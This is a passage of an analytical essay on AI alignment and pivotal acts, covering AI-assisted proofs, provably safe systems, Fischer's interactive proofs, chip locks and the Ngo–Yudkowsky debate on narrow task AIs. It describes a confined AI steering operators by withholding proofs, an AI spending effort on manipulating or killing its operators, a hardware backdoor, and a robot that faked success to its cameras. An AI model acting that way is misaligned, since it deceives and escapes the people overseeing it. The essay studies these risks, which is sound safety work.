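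Some of the money would pay for intelligence gathering. The post gives the annual budgets of America's National Security Agency and Central Intelligence Agency as $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would fund both for four years. The AI would help by attacking common forms of encryption and finding unknown flaws in software. Even if this succeeded, the organization would only know who was doing dangerous research. It would also have broken into other people's computers, which would make it harder to persuade governments to accept its moral authority. Any advantage might be brief, since AI systems already find thousands of software flaws, which people then repair, as the mathematician Petar Boyvalenkov explains in Таралеж's *Как AI може да застраши дигиталната сигурност*, a Bulgarian article on AI and encryption.

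Only the ban would stop people from building an unaligned AGI, and the author admits having thought much less about it. The organization would need international recognition, and countries would have to agree to limit the available computing power, because otherwise lone geniuses could eventually build AGI in their garages. None of these steps depends on a missing proof, so if the plan worked, the pivotal act would be a political agreement that the AI had helped sponsor.

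### The Riemann Hypothesis

When Bob asked how the Riemann Hypothesis was going to save the world, no one had yet proved it. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859, and a week before it was solved, forecasters expected a solution around 2035. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model.

The hypothesis is that all zeros of a certain function of complex numbers, apart from the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard smooth estimate by more than a constant times √*x* · log *x*.

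Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original contained malicious code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) counted 175,187 modules, all of which compiled without errors.

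This is close to the verifier in the dialogue, except that nobody burned the proof afterwards. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, observed that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ...* (2026). So for now, burning it would have made less difference than one might expect, because the world has learned roughly what Alice's oracle would have told it, that the hypothesis is provable.

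Mathematicians can now treat hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis as theorems. But Boyvalenkov doesn't expect direct practical consequences, because everyone had long worked as if the hypothesis were true. In information theory, someone who was already 95 percent sure that the oracle would output 1 gains only −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07, bits from seeing it. Boyvalenkov thinks the real value will lie in the proof's ideas, which the oracle would have destroyed.

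A proof would not affect encryption either. The hypothesis concerns how many primes there are in an interval, whereas an attacker needs the factors of one particular number. Sophie Schmieg, who writes about cryptography, described the consequences for her field as "nothing at all" in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026).

An AI developer therefore had the same chips, training methods and rivals after the announcement as before. No known alignment technique depended on the result either. Arbital was right not to count a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a pivotal act.

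The announcement did change what people believed about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky comparing the news to a private company's announcement that it has a million tons of uranium at 15 percent enrichment. That isn't weapons grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that such skill may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. Either way, the warning comes from an AI's ability to find the proof, so a useless theorem of the same difficulty would have given the same warning. If Yudkowsky is right, there is now less time to find a pivotal act.

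### A fast algorithm for hard problems

Some mathematical results would matter more in practice. The best-known open question of this kind is whether P equals NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time).

Even a proof that P equals NP might be of little use. In The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), analysts at the brokerage firm K33 cite the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has long made this point. The proof might not show how to construct the algorithm, or the algorithm might be too slow. If it took *n*⁵⁰ steps to solve a problem with *n* true-or-false variables, a problem with 100 variables would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying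 all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations would take only about 10³⁰. Alice's operators would be even worse off, because they would learn that P equals NP without seeing the proof.

A laboratory with a fast algorithm that ran on ordinary computers could break much of the encryption that protects banks and other AI companies, design better chips, and improve AI directly. The algorithm could find the smallest program that reproduces a set of data within a fixed number of steps, because anyone can check a candidate program by running it. Much of machine learning is a rough attempt to do something similar.

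So the algorithm would probably bring AGI closer for everyone who had it, without making it any safer. A careful laboratory that kept the algorithm secret might gain a longer lead, but it would still need a plan for using that lead. If the algorithm leaked, more actors would reach dangerous AI sooner.

A fast method for factoring large numbers would have fewer uses. It wouldn't help anyone align an AI, and it might help thieves steal one by breaking RSA, a common encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Boyvalenkov thinks a breakthrough that suddenly broke RSA is unlikely but can't be excluded.

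A theorem about what computers can't do would be less dangerous. OpenAI has published a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If the conjecture is true and P doesn't equal NP, no fast algorithm for many optimization problems can guarantee a better approximation than known algorithms do. Developers would learn that certain improvements are impossible, but they could continue training AI with existing methods.

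### AI mathematics in 2026

The Riemann proof came at the end of six months in which AI systems had solved a series of open problems. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September, according to International Business Times, the company said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it didn't yet say which ones.

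OpenAI also claimed in September to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find its answer and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The company had expanded these tests because its existing mathematics benchmarks left little room for higher scores, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised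 fourteen others. Lean would have caught an error like that, but only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A company representative said about half the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

One of the manuscripts contained a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8. Human experts had worked through that proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), less than two weeks later. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed a month after that.

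These systems differ from the shallow prover that Yudkowsky imagined sealed in a chamber on the Moon. Claude is not confined that way, and it discusses its work with people in ordinary language. Its success shows that AI can now do the mathematics, but not whether operators could safely confine a prover much more capable than Claude. The technology is also not controlled by any one actor. By late November, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had solved 264 problems on a Lean leaderboard for hard formal proofs, most of which were theorems that mathematicians had already proved by other means.

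The world thus has strong provers and hundreds of new theorems, but none of those theorems is known to have made an unaligned superintelligence less likely. This is good evidence against there being a pivotal act among the famous open problems, but much weaker evidence against one among theorems that nobody has thought to state. People mostly chose these problems because mathematicians cared about them, so the work was hardly a search for a pivotal theorem. If someone was 10 percent confident that such a theorem exists, and thought this work had a 5 percent chance of finding it if it did, their confidence should fall only to about 9.5 percent.

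One candidate is a proof that every system produced by a common training method becomes unaligned above a certain size. Such a proof might persuade all the major developers to stop using that method. But to state the theorem, someone would first need a mathematical definition of "unaligned" that developers accepted and a description of the training method that matched what they do.

Bob's complaint that most of the work is in thinking up the theorems is therefore stronger now than when he made it. Anyone with a precise statement whose proof would prevent an unaligned superintelligence could have an AI attempt the proof now, perhaps for the price of a few hours of computation. The more promising statements are probably about particular programs and devices, because it is at least clear how someone would use those proofs.

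## Proofs that a program or device is safe

Operators could ask an untrusted AI for a design and a proof that the design meets a formal requirement, then build it only if the proof passes a machine check. This would give them something they could use, rather than just the knowledge that a theorem is provable, and they still wouldn't have to trust the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that this is the only path to an AGI that people can be sure of controlling.

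People start by writing a specification, a formal statement of what the design must do or must never do. If the specification concerns anything outside the computer, they also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the design's behaviour affects its surroundings. The AI then searches for a design and a proof that the design meets the specification. A small program checks the proof, and then somebody builds the design.

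The AI does the hardest part of the mathematics, which is finding the proof. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python program that can check any proof in standard set theory. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof. An AI can also shorten its search by splitting the problem. There are about a trillion strings of 40 binary symbols, but if the AI can find each 20-symbol half separately, it has only about two million candidates to consider.

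### Fischer's interactive proofs

As with the provability oracle, operators could extract a design from a confined AI one bit at a time, but the AI could withhold proofs about other designs to steer the operators towards the one it preferred. Simon Fischer proposed a way to prevent this in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*. The operators would accept only one answer, such as the shortest design that meets the specification, with ties broken alphabetically.

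The AI would then have to show that no shorter design exists, and a written proof of that could be impractically long. Fischer would instead use an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier that makes secret random choices.

For example, imagine a colour-blind woman holding two balls that look identical to her. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend can always tell whether she swapped them if the colours differ, but he can only guess if they don't, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. So if he answers correctly twenty times in a row, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

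Computer scientists have proved that a fast verifier can use such exchanges to confirm the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. (This is the theorem IP = PSPACE.) One such question is whether a shorter design exists. Only the verifier's result would leave the box, and the AI could not influence which design the operators received.

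Fischer isn't sure that this is practical, because the AI might need far more computation to take part in the exchange than to find the design. He also sees a possibly fatal loophole in that the AI could still steer the operators by refusing to answer some questions. The provability oracle has the same loophole. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a related danger, that answers which are safe individually can be dangerous in combination.

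Fischer suggests running different AIs on problems of different difficulty to catch one that is holding back. Before they start, the operators could also fix their whole strategy for asking questions. But then they would need a strategy that leads to a pivotal act whenever the AI is powerful enough, and nobody has one.

Fischer thinks the operators could clearly obtain verified software and hardware, but that these probably wouldn't be pivotal, and that news of the method might attract more investment in AI. He thinks a design for nanotechnology would clearly be pivotal, but he doesn't know whether anyone could write the specification. He also considers asking for AI designs that people can understand, which might lead to a safe task AGI, but somebody would first have to define mathematically which designs count as understandable.

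### Sorting a list and harming nobody

The one-line specification for a sorting program requires that, for every input list, the output contains the same items in ascending order. If the author forgets to require the same items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. This is a small example of the specification gap, the difference between a formal statement and what its authors want to be true in the world.

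For sorting, people can mostly close the gap. The full statement still allows a program that takes a thousand years or secretly sends the list to a stranger, but people can add clauses about running time and network access, which require only a model of the computer.

A formal statement that a device harms nobody would have to be long. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that it would require formal definitions of harm and causation, as well as a world model that predicts whether an action will hurt someone. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for instance, can depend on many facts about the person who follows it.

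In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the aim was to make harm impossible according to the laws of physics. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he co-wrote the following year, says that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which people have to learn by observation.

A proof therefore shows only that the device meets the specification *if the world model is right*. No proof can certify that the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way of allowing for error. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a device that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

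(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second. The guaranteed probability that the device stays within the specification is then about 92 percent for a day but only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a year, although the device may well be safer than the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and having a simpler backup ready to take over.

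The value of ε is hard to estimate when the designer is hostile. If one design in a million is dangerous despite being safe according to the model, an AI that could examine a billion designs would have about a thousand dangerous ones to choose from. Fischer's method would take away that choice, but the shortest design that meets a faulty specification could still be dangerous by accident. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that an easily measured substitute for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once an AI optimizes for it.

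People are especially hard to model. The same paper proposes listing a range of things each person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case, so nobody has to predict what people will do. But a wider range leaves the system less freedom to act. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might never be able to drive.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. The first is that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might be inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read. If the operators asked the AI to write it out, they would be trusting the AI again. The second reply is more convincing. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about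 the world, and a formal model at least lets people examine them.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem is an apparent objection to the whole approach. It implies that no program can examine *every* possible program and correctly determine whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) applies this to the question of whether an AI's outputs would always satisfy a given test.

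The proof is by contradiction. If a perfect verifier existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the code passes and behaves well if it fails. The verifier would be wrong either way, so a perfect verifier can't exist.

The theorem also implies that no test can correctly judge every possible sorting program, but programmers can still write a particular one and prove that it works. A verifier can also avoid the problem by rejecting any program that comes without a proof it can check, though it will reject some correct programs as a result.

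Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts that developers have already proved to have the desired property. One of their constructions adds a judge, a program that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. As long as the AI always finishes computing, the combined system provably satisfies the judge. They admit that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge, which is another case of the specification gap. The guarantee also covers only individual outputs, so if someone runs the AI in a loop as an agent, it doesn't ensure that the whole series of actions is acceptable.

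The theorem strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory. An inspector could in principle test a real computer on every input, but an AI that accepts inputs of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. So an inspector has no general way to determine whether a rival's neural network is safe. The inspector could instead require developers to prove their systems are safe, but that helps only if the inspector can stop those who don't.

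### The research programmes

Tegmark and Omohundro want developers to deploy only AGIs made of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. They expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so developers would use them to discover knowledge and algorithms, then convert the results into ordinary programs. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are better at learning, not at running what they have learned. However, they don't demonstrate such a conversion for anything like a modern language model, and they acknowledge that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, by which time it could be too late. They hope that a second AI could extract the knowledge by studying the network from outside.

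*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a broader programme. A proven upper limit on the probability of harm would also be enough, and developers could keep an AI they don't understand as long as a verifier approves what it does.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this idea with £59 million. Its programme began from a thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). The original goal, as ARIA described it, was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple's successor, Ammann (2026), adds in a revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme was meant to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

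AI has become much better at proving things about software. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When AI had to write the verified code itself, it succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. These rates have probably risen since. His team was also working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

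The same rapid progress in general models led ARIA to move £18 million it had set aside for training specialized AI models to tools that any AI could use. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a planned call for applications that control physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

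Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme, which ends in 2027, therefore develops ways for people to examine them and find what is missing.

The programme's aim has also shifted towards making society more resilient, because Ammann considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA adds that events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme still tries to make important systems safer, but it no longer counts on verification becoming mandatory for every AI developer.

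### Whether verified systems would stop anyone else

Cheap verified software would make it harder to steal a laboratory's AI, and harder for an AI to break into power grids or weapons systems. Operators could then safely run an AI that was somewhat better at hacking, which would raise C_s. But this wouldn't prevent anyone from training an unaligned ASI on their own computers. The ASI also might not need to exploit a software flaw, since Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AGIs to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

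The case for verified chips is better. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine chips that run only code with a proof of compliance, work only in approved places, and need a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator. The regulator could shut down an AI by withholding the tokens. If all powerful chips worked this way, nobody could use them to train an unverified ASI without permission.

This proposal avoids the hardest part of the specification gap. "This chip does nothing without a valid token" is much closer to the sorting example than to "this device harms nobody", because it doesn't refer to harm or human values. People could therefore enforce a limit on computing power before anyone knew how to specify a safe ASI.

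Proofs might also help governments that distrust one another agree on such a limit, because each could check the design itself instead of relying on the others' word. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which countries could ratify largely because they could verify one another's actions.

A real chip can differ from the design in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor, and a proof about the chip's logic would not cover this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose securing the factories and adding sensors that erase a chip's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Those measures would need their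 own specifications and world models.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him pointing out that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. He also suspects that the only AGI anyone could prove safe would be a fictitious one that needed an infeasible amount of computation. These are serious objections to a proof that an AGI will treat people well, but weaker ones to a proof about a lock on a chip, because physicists understand the relevant physics well and a lock is vastly simpler than an AGI.

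The more serious problem is getting the locks onto everyone's chips. A verified chip does not restrict an unverified one, and many unverified chips already exist. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their plan needs global standards and a legal requirement for all makers of powerful hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that technical solutions are insufficient unless people implement them globally.

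Even a small gap in coverage could eventually matter. Suppose locks covered 95 percent of the world's computing power, and building an ASI took 40 percent of the total. The unlocked 5 percent would be too little at first, but it would be enough after three years if better algorithms halved the requirement every year.

Developers might adopt verification voluntarily if the burden were small. Dalrymple and colleagues hope it would be, because developers could reuse the same specifications and methods for many systems. Voluntary adoption would reduce the number of dangerous projects, but it wouldn't stop a developer who chose not to use verification. It would also require the specification for a safe general AI that the chip lock was supposed to make unnecessary.

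A verified lock could be part of a pivotal act, but governments would also have to make it compulsory almost everywhere. The AI would contribute a lot if governments already wanted a limit and were held back mainly by the fear that others would cheat, but little if they didn't believe in the danger or hoped to win the race. ARIA's experience is mild evidence that the contribution would be small, since its directors came to expect less international agreement even as proof tools improved.

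Fischer rates nanotechnology more highly because it might let the operators stop rival projects without anyone's consent. But to get a safe design from an untrusted AI, they would have to specify in advance everything the machinery must not do to the people around it.

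## Whether a narrow engineering task can be done by a narrow system

Operators would have much less to fear from an AI whose knowledge was limited to molecular engineering, because they wouldn't need to forbid it from doing things it lacked the knowledge to do. But even a narrow engineering task may require general abilities that the AI could also use for many other tasks.

### Red cars and blue cars

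In a 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky used the comparison of training a system to drive red cars but not blue ones. Nearly everything a driver has to learn, such as steering and judging distances, is the same for both colours. Training strengthens whatever internal patterns get the red car to its destination, and those patterns work equally well in a blue car, so the system learns to drive blue cars whether the developers want it to or not. They could train it to refuse, but they would then be relying on its obedience, which a narrow system was supposed to make unnecessary.

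Yudkowsky thinks someone who understood minds well enough could design a red-car specialist. His claim is about what training is likely to produce first and what developers could manage in the few months or years before their rivals catch up.

Yudkowsky's evidence comes partly from human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains also let us build nuclear power plants. The brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, had expected developers to train AI separately for many domains. But GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler design and was more general than even Yudkowsky had predicted.

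The comparison makes the conclusion look easier than it is, because everybody knows that paint has nothing to do with driving, but nobody knows how much molecular engineering has in common with manipulating people. Yudkowsky argued that this ignorance makes people overestimate how separate abilities are, since they can't see the shared machinery. Ngo answered that it also makes them lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear. So ignorance alone doesn't support either position, and asking what particular tasks require is more useful.

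### From theorems to engineering

The tasks that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed can be roughly ranked by safety. Theorem proving is at the safe end because a prover doesn't need a model of the physical world.

Analysing data requires a model of the world. Suppose physicists give an AI the records of a particle collider. It has to invent hypotheses about what caused the readings, and people may have to judge its explanations, so they could accept one that is merely persuasive. But the AI neither built nor ran the collider, so it had no influence over the data. Yudkowsky granted that such a system would be more dangerous than one that did only mathematics, but maybe less dangerous than one that worked as an active scientist.

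An active scientist also designs experiments, which takes planning. A good experiment gives different results depending on which hypothesis is true, so the AI has to search for arrangements that will have particular effects. If it can do this well, it has much of what it needs to search for arrangements with other effects.

Engineering in the open world is harder still, because a machine working outside the laboratory meets conditions its designer didn't foresee. Yudkowsky said this is why nanosystems released to destroy AI chips would take an enormous amount of alignment work. He still considered engineering nanosystems less dangerous than asking an AI to solve alignment, which would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

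Ngo saw no sharp steps on this scale. He thought some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and that reading a file of collider results is very unlike having a body. He also thought that good science requires much less influence over the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of influence matters less than the facilities needed to have any. His example was that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine would be asking for almost as much as asking for millions.

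The vaccine example is a good argument against the idea that a little planning is harmless. But planning is dangerous only when the system also has a model of something worth planning about. AlphaZero is harmless, however well it plans at chess, because it models only a board and pieces. A system that did molecular engineering would need a much richer model, though perhaps not one that included people.

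Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could build nanotechnology the way beavers build dams, using a collection of specialized learning abilities without any general understanding of engineering. His answer was "Perhaps, but not by default". No animal has evolved to smelt iron for better claws, although iron claws would be useful, and he took this as a hint that some achievements need general intelligence. He admitted that animals are an unreliable guide to AI, since none of them plays chess either. Ngo added that some things that are hard to evolve, such as wheels, are trivial for engineers, so human engineers might fill the gaps in a less general AI's abilities.

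The scale matters to Yudkowsky because of where pivotal acts fall on it. He knew of none that an AI could perform just by examining someone else's data, though he would have welcomed one that required only excellent pattern recognition as much as one that required only a proof.

### Understanding much and pursuing little

Ngo placed more hope in a system that understands a great deal but has few ambitions. Humans evolved in tribes where power was an advantage, and evolution did very little to make them good at science. Developers who train an AI to make predictions or answer questions are doing roughly the opposite. Ngo therefore expected it to be significantly easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world.

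He also thought that people are so versatile partly because genes carry little information. Children inherit almost none of their parents' knowledge and must learn it themselves, which favours brains that can learn nearly anything. Developers can copy everything one model has learned into the next, so AI may be under less pressure to become versatile. Yudkowsky agreed with the point about genes.

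Ngo imagined an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might be excellent at those but become incoherent after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember what it was doing for that long. GPT-3 seemed to fit this description, because it could reason about many subjects but became incoherent if it ran for long.

Yudkowsky regarded a limited attention span as a sensible precaution that wouldn't be enough by itself. He recalled that developers had trained the language model Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000. If the AI scientist's attention span grew by the same factor, three days would become a month. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten, though a factor of a hundred would have surprised him a little.

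Developers can also complete long projects using AI systems that each work on only a small part. A team called Humanfia does this on the Lean leaderboard for formal proofs. Its software splits a theorem into smaller statements, splits those again, and gives the pieces to separate sessions of general AI models. One of its proofs filled 5,271 files. This suggests that Ngo's forgetful scientist could do valuable work, but it also makes forgetfulness a weak safeguard, because an ordinary program can keep track of the project.

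Much of the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky was about whether an AI is safer if it only writes plans. Ngo distinguished between a system that works out how someone could reach a goal in an imaginary situation and one that tries to reach a goal itself. Yudkowsky accepted that the planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that its operators could describe the real world to it and carry out whatever it wrote, so only a line or so of code would separate it from the system they had feared.

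Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who moderated the exchange, described a hypothetical company-founding plan that succeeds almost every time anyone tries it. The plan works because it contains superhumanly good instructions for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weaknesses. Carrying it out would be alarming even if the machine that produced it had no wishes. A plan that reliably reaches a difficult goal has to deal with whatever gets in the way, which sometimes includes people.

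I find this argument convincing for plans that have to overcome opponents. A design for a stronger alloy also has to meet a demanding target, but the obstacles are physical rather than human. So the argument applies more strongly to deploying a pivotal technology than to designing one.

Ngo asked whether training could at least get an AI to spend 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating whoever would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that designed nanosystems would be lethal even if it spent only 1 percent of its thinking on killing the operators. If the AI did as much thinking as a thousand researchers, 1 percent would equal ten researchers working full time on killing them. For the operators to be safe, the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought. Neither had a way to estimate what share training would produce.

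### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky often poses a modest-sounding test problem for alignment. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical at the cellular level, but not necessarily at the molecular level.

Duplicating a strawberry cell by cell tests capability, because nobody can do it and an AI would probably have to invent something like nanotechnology. The task also tests whether developers can direct the AI to make strawberries rather than something it would prefer to make. The instruction to do nothing else tests restraint. An AI that covered the Earth in identical pairs of strawberries would pass the first test and partly pass the second, but fail the third.

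Critics find the problem unnatural because nobody needs duplicate strawberries. It is also unclear what "nothing else" allows, since the AI must get atoms and electricity from somewhere. Defenders reply that people could put everything the AI needs in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and then require it not to steer events outside.

One critic preferred a test associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. It would be easy to see whether the robot had affected anything outside the home. But a person could steer that robot by remote control, so the test wouldn't show whether anyone can direct and restrain an AI that does what people can't. Defenders chose a harder problem because it seems to them about as difficult as the most promising pivotal acts, and difficult in the same way.

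A more serious objection is that copying strawberries may be harder than a pivotal act. Nearly two people die every second, and an AI that cared about them and knew it could help would have trouble doing nothing else, so even a well-aligned AI might fail the test. The test also requires a very strange motivation. As far as anyone can tell, people and animals don't develop a single desire that disappears once it is satisfied. Whatever thoughts led an AI to make the first pair of strawberries would probably lead it to make another. The critic who raised this objection suspected that building an AGI that fills the future with dogs would be far easier than building one that passes the test.

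Other critics think "without undesirable side effects" depends on so much about human values that it might be simpler to have an AI learn what its user wants in general. They argue that an agent's preferences may have a neat mathematical definition, but that leaving everything else alone probably doesn't. Yudkowsky answers that people's preferences about unfamiliar futures are much harder to extract, especially for a very intelligent AI whose human teachers can be fooled. A MIRI colleague worried that developers might have only months or a few years to get it right.

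These objections mean that a pivotal act might be possible even if nobody can solve the strawberry problem. The operators of a task AGI need it to leave matters outside its task to them. An AI that cared about people might conceivably do that, so it doesn't have to be indifferent to everything except its task. But the operators also need it to stop, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

### Restrictions on a task AGI

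Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of users who ask an AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink. They want it to *just* paint the cars, without also painting everything else in case some of it counts as a car, or running over people who are in the way. The article breaks this "just" into separate restrictions, each with its own unsolved problem.

An AI may keep working even if its makers restrict it to a task it can finish. Suppose it cares only about the probability that a certain car is pink, and after painting the car it is 99.9 percent sure. It could still add a second coat, a camera and an armed guard to reach 99.99 percent, because its goal gives it no reason to save the effort. If its makers let it settle for anything above 99 percent, it might build another AI that pursues pinkness without limit, because that would also meet the threshold. Nobody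 has a definition of "good enough" that makes an AI stop and also prevents it from giving the task to another AI that won't.

Another restriction is to penalize large effects of any kind, in the hope that "big" is easier to define than "bad". In simplified form, the AI would choose the plan with the highest value of

P(success) − λ × impact,

where λ (lambda) sets how heavily impact counts. If λ is too low, an AI that has to fill a cauldron might use self-replicating robots that go on to flood the neighbourhood. If it is too high, the AI does nothing. Even with a sensible λ, Arbital warns, the AI might freeze its surroundings to keep them from changing, tamper with people's brains so they don't notice the pink cars, or cancel out the benefits its users wanted.

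A pivotal act makes this harder because it is meant to have an enormous effect. The penalty would have to ignore the intended effect and count everything else, including any consequences of that effect that nobody listed.

The users should also be able to abort the task at any moment, which requires a quick way to wind down the whole plan with little further impact. Having the AI switch itself off isn't enough if it has already built nanomachines that carry on working. A safe abort button therefore depends on the measure of impact that nobody has yet found.

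Conservatism is the idea that an AI should stay close to the examples it has seen. If the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category while 4, 14 and 28 don't, a simple rule is "all odd numbers", but a conservative rule is "all primes between 3 and 19". A conservative AI that has seen twenty good burritos would make a twenty-first very much like them, so nobody would have to show it a poisonous burrito labelled as bad. This looks promising for familiar things like burritos, but a pivotal act would probably need something unprecedented, such as a nanofactory, and nobody has safe examples of those to show the AI. The AI could ask its users to approve each unfamiliar step, but they might not understand what they were approving.

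All these restrictions assume that the AI is pursuing the right goal. If someone holds up objects in front of a camera while a colleague presses a button for each strawberry, the AI may learn to seek strawberries, or it may learn to seek whatever makes the colleague press the button. A commenter on the Arbital page describes a real robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot. Instead, it held the block far from the slot, in a position where the cameras made it look as if it were inside. The researchers fixed this by also giving the system the positions of the robot's joints. They could do this because they noticed that the block was in the wrong place, and a similar error would be harder to notice in a machine made of molecules.

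### Topics the AI must not think about

Yudkowsky told Ngo that about 98 percent of the first alignment solution to work in real life would be "don't think about all these topics", meaning topics that are dangerous and unnecessary for the task. If an AI never thought about its operators, it couldn't plan to deceive them. Some proposals would confine its attention to objects smaller than ten micrometres, or to a few cubic feet of space. That would require control over an AI's thoughts, but developers' control is mostly over its outputs.

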